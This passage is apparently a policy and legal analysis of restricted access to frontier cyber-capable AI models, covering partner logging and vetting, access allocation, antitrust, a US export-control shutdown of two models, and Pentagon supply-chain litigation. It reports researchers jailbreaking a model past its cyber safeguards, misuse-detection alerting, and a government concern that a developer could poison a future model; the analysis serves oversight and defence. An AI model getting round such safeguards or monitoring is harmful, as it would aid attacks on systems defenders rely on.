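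Logs let someone check whether partners obey these limits. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this overrode contracts that had promised customers no retention, and business customers could not opt out. Thirty days would have covered the roughly two weeks during which the April group is known to have used Mythos Preview. But if nobody noticed a theft until the seventh week, the records of how it began would be gone. Keeping logs longer is also risky, because they describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

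Under Anthropic's planned alternative, large customers store the records under their own encryption keys. When an automated system flags possible misuse, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This is a good way for an honest company to catch a dishonest employee, but it doesn't work if the company itself is dishonest, because the alert goes to the culprit. For a model without cyber safeguards, a government should insist that someone outside the customer's organisation also gets the alerts.

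Staff vetting should cover everyone with access to the model, including both the developer's and the customer's contractors. Anthropic's October terms require background checks on a customer's staff at the middle access level and above. A single check won't catch an employee who turns dishonest later, so the customer should renew the checks, and access should end automatically when someone changes jobs.

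Partners and developers should also have to report unauthorised use to each other and to a named government office within a day or so, even if nobody was harmed. Because of its injury requirement, California's SB 53 would not reliably produce such a report. Outsiders learned of the April access from journalists.

The contract should also list the grounds for ending a partner's access. The developer needs to be able to cut off a single account or a whole organisation immediately, and should then give reasons and hear an appeal within days. A partner that loses access should keep the findings it already has, so that it can finish any repairs it has started.

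### Dividing 100 places

Suppose a government and a developer have 100 places to fill and are comparing a split that favours large firms with a more mixed one. The numbers below are made up, except for the limit of 75 users, which Anthropic sets for an organisation at its middle access level. An organisation counts as "protected" if its systems become safer because a holder of one of the places repaired something it uses.

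| Group | Staff accounts per place | Organisations protected per place | Large-firm split | Mixed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms | 75 | 10,000 for each of the first ten, then 500 | 40 | 10 |
| Banks | 25 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Utilities | 5 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Open-source projects | 3 | 2,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Small security firms | 10 | 40 clients | 5 | 25 |
| **Total accounts** | | | 3,675 | 1,575 |
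| **Total organisations protected** | | | 165,230 | 151,040 |

The mixed split protects about 9 per cent fewer organisations but uses less than half as many accounts. The large-firm split does badly because the first ten cloud firms serve most of the market, so the other thirty add many employees but few new customers.

Suppose that each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft or misuse in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident that year is then 31 per cent for the large-firm split and 15 per cent for the mixed one. But small organisations usually have weaker security. If accounts at utilities, open-source projects and small security firms are ten times as risky as the rest, the chance rises to 41 per cent for the large-firm split and 43 per cent for the mixed one. The choice therefore depends on how much riskier a small organisation's account is, which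 nobody seems to have measured for these programmes. A government could reduce that difference by paying for managed devices and secure logins at the small organisations it admits.

The example also shows a flaw in counting the organisations protected. That count values a water utility at one two-thousandth of an open-source project, and most people who rely on the utility for water would value it more highly. Even so, giving each small utility its own place is an inefficient way to protect them. Twenty-five places would protect only 25 utilities, while the same number of security firms could protect up to 1,000 clients, and a government could require that many of those clients be utilities.

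The 2,000 figure for open-source projects is optimistic. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI can rapidly increase the number of bug reports while maintainers' capacity to check and release fixes stays much the same. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April. A project with two volunteers could not do that, and access without money for reviewers might only give them a longer list of bugs they have no time to fix.

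### Can a refused company sue?

A small security firm that loses its place to a larger rival may suspect an unlawful attempt to shut it out, but no company appears to have filed a competition complaint in the United States or the EU over being refused a restricted-access model. Critics have made the looser argument that secret rules favour large firms. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wants the White House framework published. The critics may well be right, but a policy can favour large firms without anyone breaking competition law.

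In the United States, the firm would probably rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main law against monopolisation. The firm would have to prove that the developer has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by excluding competitors. Courts usually let even a monopolist choose its customers. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. But in *Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as at or near the outer boundary of liability.

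Some lower courts also recognise an "essential facilities" doctrine, which applies when a monopolist controls something that a competitor can't reasonably duplicate and refuses to share it, although sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine. According to John Taladay, summarised in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023), the doctrine causes discomfort because it makes an owner give up part of its property to a rival that presumably invested nothing in it.

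A hospital would be very unlikely to succeed under either theory, because it doesn't compete with Anthropic. A code-scanning firm now competes with Anthropic's Claude Security, but it would struggle to show that Anthropic has a monopoly, because OpenAI and Google run similar programmes and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Mythos 5. The claim would have been stronger in April, although GPT-5.5 was already close behind Anthropic's model.

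EU law on refusal to supply starts from *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment about a newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, a dominant company's refusal is unlawful under *Bronner* if the product is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition in a downstream market, and it has no objective justification. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. A model that a developer sells to hundreds of outside organisations might count as such a platform, so a European claimant has a somewhat better chance than an American one. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer is dominant.

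The Court accepted in the Android Auto case that a company may refuse access that would compromise the security of its platform. But a developer that gives security as its reason has to act consistently with it. If it rejects one firm for lacking background checks while admitting a competitor that also lacks them, security will look like an excuse. Publishing its criteria and applying them in the same way to everyone would help a developer defend itself.

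Developers take a bigger legal risk if they agree with each other on whom to refuse than if each decides alone, because US and EU law treat agreements between competitors more strictly. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. A court could reject a similar defense of a shared blacklist of applicants, even if the developers had good intentions.

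Informal government approval probably wouldn't protect a developer from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case about oil companies fixing prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme gave no immunity from antitrust law. The defence would be even harder to make because the White House has said that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies.

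## Using export controls to cut off access

Antitrust law may help a company that a developer refuses to serve, but not one that the government has ordered the developer to cut off. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, every user of the two models lost access because of such an order. The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, which Congress and officials wrote mainly for goods, software and technical plans that leave the country.

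### How export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the federal government can restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no permission, but for some the exporter must first get a licence from BIS. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use.

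An export usually means sending or taking an item out of the United States. A re-export moves the item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country. A deemed export doesn't cross a border. If a company in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

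BIS normally sets these requirements by publishing a regulation, but it can also impose one on a single company through an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect without public comment, and BIS does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered two online services and every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

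### From the release to the shutdown

The episode began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models.

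Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

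The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic cut them off too. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. An account may show that the customer is a bank in New York, but not that the engineer using the model is an Indian citizen. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies also build models into internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on requests from foreign staff.

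With so little time and the threat of prosecution, Anthropic had no real alternative to shutting off Fable 5, which was available to hundreds of millions of people. But only vetted organisations had Mythos 5, so with a few days' notice Anthropic could probably have kept it running for American staff at many of them.

The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that barring foreign staff from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

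### The partial return and the end of the controls

On 26 June, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the exemption covered whole organisations, Anthropic needed to know only where a user worked, not the user's nationality. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts the number of listed companies and institutions at more than 100. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

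| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national | In force until BIS sends another letter |
| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No change | Commerce can change the list at any time |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Commerce can reimpose the controls |

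The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government about doing so.

DW, citing a copy of the last letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

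Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day. It promised officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

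Anthropic had already been doing some of this, having worked with government testers for nearly two years. The executive order of 2 June lets developers decline to cooperate, but Anthropic now risked another export ban if it stopped cooperating.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or serve a military-intelligence purpose. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

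Neither provision fits the order easily. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 concerns a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order also covered Canadians and Germans. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence purpose the models would serve. Commerce's best answer is probably that a user in a friendly country could pass access on to someone in Russia. That risk would justify controls on resale or anonymous accounts, but it would hardly justify denying access to Canadian engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

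Section 4817 suits the concern better because it deals with new technology rather than particular spies. But Congress limited it to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. No published account of the letter mentions such a process for these models.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both provisions also apply only if there is an export, re-export or transfer. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive an answer, but the weights do not move. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

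The weights are the clearest case for export controls, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. But a control on the weights would affect only foreign staff who handle them directly. It would not affect customers, because none of them handle the weights.

Some answers might also qualify as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so detailed instructions for building it could need a licence. However, the order named the two models rather than a type of answer, and most requests to Fable 5 had nothing to do with controlled items.

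The government's position is weakest on access in general. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce's strongest argument is that a rival laboratory can gain some of a model's ability without access to its weights by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the human-readable source code, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner object code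 as a deemed export.

The comparison is fair, but it understates the argument from distillation. A laboratory that distills a model by asking it millions of systematic questions is taking technology out of the country. That would support a limit on bulk use by foreign AI companies, but not a rule that treats a single question from an ordinary foreign user as an export.

Congress and Commerce have both acted as though remote use needed separate treatment. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. In November BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips abroad. It requires a licence to ship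 the chips to overseas data centres that supply these companies with large amounts of computing power, so it controls a physical shipment.

Neither step is conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt, and the November rule is about computing power, not finished models. But together with BIS's 2016 explanation, the two steps make the government's reading the weaker one. The November rule also formally rescinded a never-enforced Biden-era regulation that had put some model weights on the control list, so the administration discarded the clearest legal basis it could have had.

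The order is legally doubtful because the models were hosted, but hosting also made it effective. Customers had no copies, so Anthropic could turn the models off. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models.

### What a lawsuit could argue

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Congress exempted export controls under the 2018 act from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. The export regulations allow appeals against many decisions, but these go to an under secretary in the same department, and in this case the secretary had signed the letter.

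Courts can still consider whether an official has exceeded the powers Congress granted. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada and a contractual right to use Fable 5, sued on that basis on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise executive action of vast economic or political significance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the president's emergency tariffs.

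Legion also argued that Fable 5's answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions statute protects. That argument probably would not help much, because Lutnick had cited a different statute. The export regulations have their own exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls a plausible defence. The defence looks weak here, because almost anyone could use Fable 5 but nobody could obtain a copy.

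Anthropic could also have made a constitutional argument against the letter, which gave no reasons. In *Ralls* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its American wind farms, and Anthropic could have argued something similar. But the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade, and the government could reply that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. A free speech claim would be difficult because, as Tech Policy Press observes, the government could still control exports of code after the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

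Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which took 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may get faster and better results than litigation. But no court seems to have settled whether the order was lawful. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, so the government could then argue that there was nothing left to decide.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

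The government had good reason to take a jailbreak of Fable 5 seriously, because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the export control was a last resort. He also stressed that the warning came from a credible partner of both sides. That partner, Amazon, is an investor and stood to lose from a shutdown. This makes its warning more believable, although Amazon also develops competing models.

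An administration official told Axios another reason, which was that the models had to stay locked until the government's national security systems were better defended, and that this could happen within weeks. The aim is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the ban was based on nationality. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and a foreign spy could borrow an American's account.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

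Over the following two weeks, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and at least eight other models could do that too, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

The comparison shows that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because strong and weak models can both succeed on easy flaws. To learn what the jailbreak could unlock, a tester would have to try it on targets that only Mythos 5 can break. Anthropic says it unlocked no such ability. But the company's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, so officials had some reason to want evidence beyond the company's own account.

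They could have asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, for an independent opinion. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had considered weak enough to justify a worldwide ban.

More than 80 executives and security experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also opposed the order and signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it. The R Street Institute quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and saw only "questions normal defenders would ask AI". She called the government's response an "own goal". Nvidia had an interest in the matter as a Glasswing partner, but the signatories included people who would have been among the victims if Fable 5 had helped attackers.

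### Was the order political?

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

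However, that ruling was about a different department and a different law. Amazon's report was real, and Commerce negotiated with Anthropic every day until it lifted the controls, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. But OpenAI had received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after it had launched.

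Hostility towards Anthropic may explain why officials chose such a harsh measure, but it is less likely to explain why they acted at all. Nothing published proves either claim. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a developer must do to remove it. Lutnick explained very little in public when he lifted the controls, saying that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

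### How well the instrument worked

The order's great advantage was speed. Both models were offline within hours, while a new regulation would have taken far longer. That speed would have mattered a great deal if an attacker had been using Fable 5 against a power grid at the time.

The export-control order was imprecise. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also banned Mythos 5, whose users already had the model without its cyber safeguards and so had no use for the jailbreak. Taking Mythos 5 away from them did nothing to fix the jailbreak. The order also left older models on sale that could find the same flaws.

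The evidence was thin for such a severe measure. Officials relied on a private report from one company about another, and it is unclear whether any third party had checked it. Lutnick set no deadline for checking the report afterwards and no standard that Anthropic could meet to get the ban lifted. Anthropic also had no quick route to an independent appeal.

Much of the harm fell on defenders. The organisations on the June list lost access to Mythos 5 for at least 14 days, and other partners lost it for at least 18. On 8 December, 182 days after the release of Mythos 5, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with it. The ban therefore took up about 8 per cent of the 182-day head start for the listed organisations and about 10 per cent for the others. The real loss was somewhat smaller because they could still use Anthropic's other models.

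Some of the negative effects were permanent. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

Customers also learned that the government could take away a model they depended on. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), said users would expect the same risk with future models from OpenAI and Google. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at Commerce, lists night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged buyers to go elsewhere. He is just as sceptical of loose controls, and thinks technical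 fixes never last. If he is right about fixes, there will be more jailbreaks, and a government that bans a model over each one will soon drive most customers away.

The order led Anthropic to fix the flaw and promise closer cooperation. But the company had let officials and outside testers spend thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, so a written demand with a short deadline might have achieved the same. Sacks would reply that officials had asked and Anthropic had refused. Without a record of what officials asked for and what evidence they offered, it is impossible to tell who was being unreasonable.

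### A narrower order

Lutnick could have written a better letter on 12 June, even with the same doubtful authority. He could have let vetted organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 from the start, instead of two weeks later. For Fable 5, he could have required a licence only if Anthropic kept answering cybersecurity requests from unverified foreign users. Anthropic already had classifiers that diverted such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and it could have made them stricter for all unverified users until it fixed the flaw. Programmers would have had more requests diverted, but users such as translators and tax advisers would hardly have been affected.

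The letter should also have come with a written description of the jailbreak, classified if necessary. CAISI could then have reproduced it and run the same tasks on models already on sale. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by written findings within 30 days. He thinks 72 hours is enough because the testers would be checking one specific claim against results they already have. If the older models did as well as Fable 5, the restriction would end. If they didn't, it would continue for perhaps two weeks and then lapse unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons.

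Officials would need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify an order. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The criteria are sensible, but the government should do the scoring, because the companies have an interest in low scores.

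A developer would need to prepare more for an order like this than for a simple shutdown. It would need a way to restrict one kind of use without switching off the rest, tested before an emergency, and staff who could receive an order on a Friday evening and act on it. For a restricted model, it would also have to know where each customer is based and who owns it, and trace access through resellers and other companies' products. Customers could check their own employees' nationalities and keep the records.

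Checking the nationality of everyone who uses a mass-market product is a much worse idea. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect citizenship data. Collecting this data from hundreds of millions of people would be costly and intrusive, and would not stop a spy from using someone else's account.

If a jailbreak unlocked most of Mythos 5's abilities and criminals were already using it, a narrow order would be the wrong response, and the developer should suspend the model for everyone. But export law covers only transfers abroad or to foreign nationals, so it gives the government no power to cut off an American user. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If developers learn to tell them apart, the same letter would leave American criminals connected, and only Congress could give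 the government the power to cut them off.

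## Buying the model, excluding its developer or compelling supply

In March, a week after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it limits government purchase and use of the supplier's products. Yet by the time of the June export order, federal agencies were using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Any government that wants a restricted-access model can likewise accept the developer's terms, do without the developer, or try to compel it.

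### The argument over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The relationship went well at first, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

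In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth believed that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

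The two men met on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

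Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letters on 4 March.

The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a copy running on military systems. The Pentagon already had the software and wanted permission to use it in two more ways.

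### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The second, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

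| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more generally |
| The risk officials must show | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
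| Steps before exclusion | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; an explanation to Congress | Similar findings, plus notice to the supplier and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases |
| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

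Under section 4713, the supplier has 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Under either law, the secretary can keep a supplier out of a contractor's work for the Pentagon, but he cannot stop the contractor from using Claude in its unrelated business or exclude Anthropic from other agencies. The 2018 act has a separate procedure for wider exclusion orders. The government had not used it against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, so Trump's government-wide ban rested on a social media post.

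### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She had already blocked the government's measures temporarily in March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to models once the military is running them. It can update a model only by supplying a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

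By the end, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It said the difference was trust, citing what it called Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert acts by an adversary, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

She also found that officials had skipped steps. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

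Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

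The Pentagon's concern was partly reasonable because nobody can inspect a large AI model and prove that it has no hidden behaviour. Testing therefore cannot entirely replace trust in the company that trained the model. But this applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models. A public argument about contract terms is also poor evidence of planned sabotage, because a saboteur would do better to sign the contract and avoid attention.

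### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs.

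Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges were among those who filed amicus briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A fellow of the America First Policy Institute filed the only amicus brief supporting the Pentagon.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk under the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk, as HSF Kramer explained in November. The majority also thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

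Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Her disagreement was over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, and she evidently thought it did not. (The Clearinghouse's summary reports the opposite, but that would have put her on the majority's side.)

The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other. Three weeks before the appeals decision, the government told the court that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The wording matters too, since "any person" who may "manipulate" a product covers far more than an adversary who may subvert one. But every software company can influence its own product, so if that ability and a loss of trust are enough, an agency could exclude almost any supplier it has quarrelled with.

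Anthropic makes much the same point in its 13 October petition for the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The argument about notice looks strong, because the Pentagon claimed urgency yet gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating a contract.

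In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary rather than on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

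For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the ruling.

The designation's practical effect is wider than its legal effect. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude in both military and civilian work may well find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that the two uses are separate.

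### Agencies that wanted Mythos anyway

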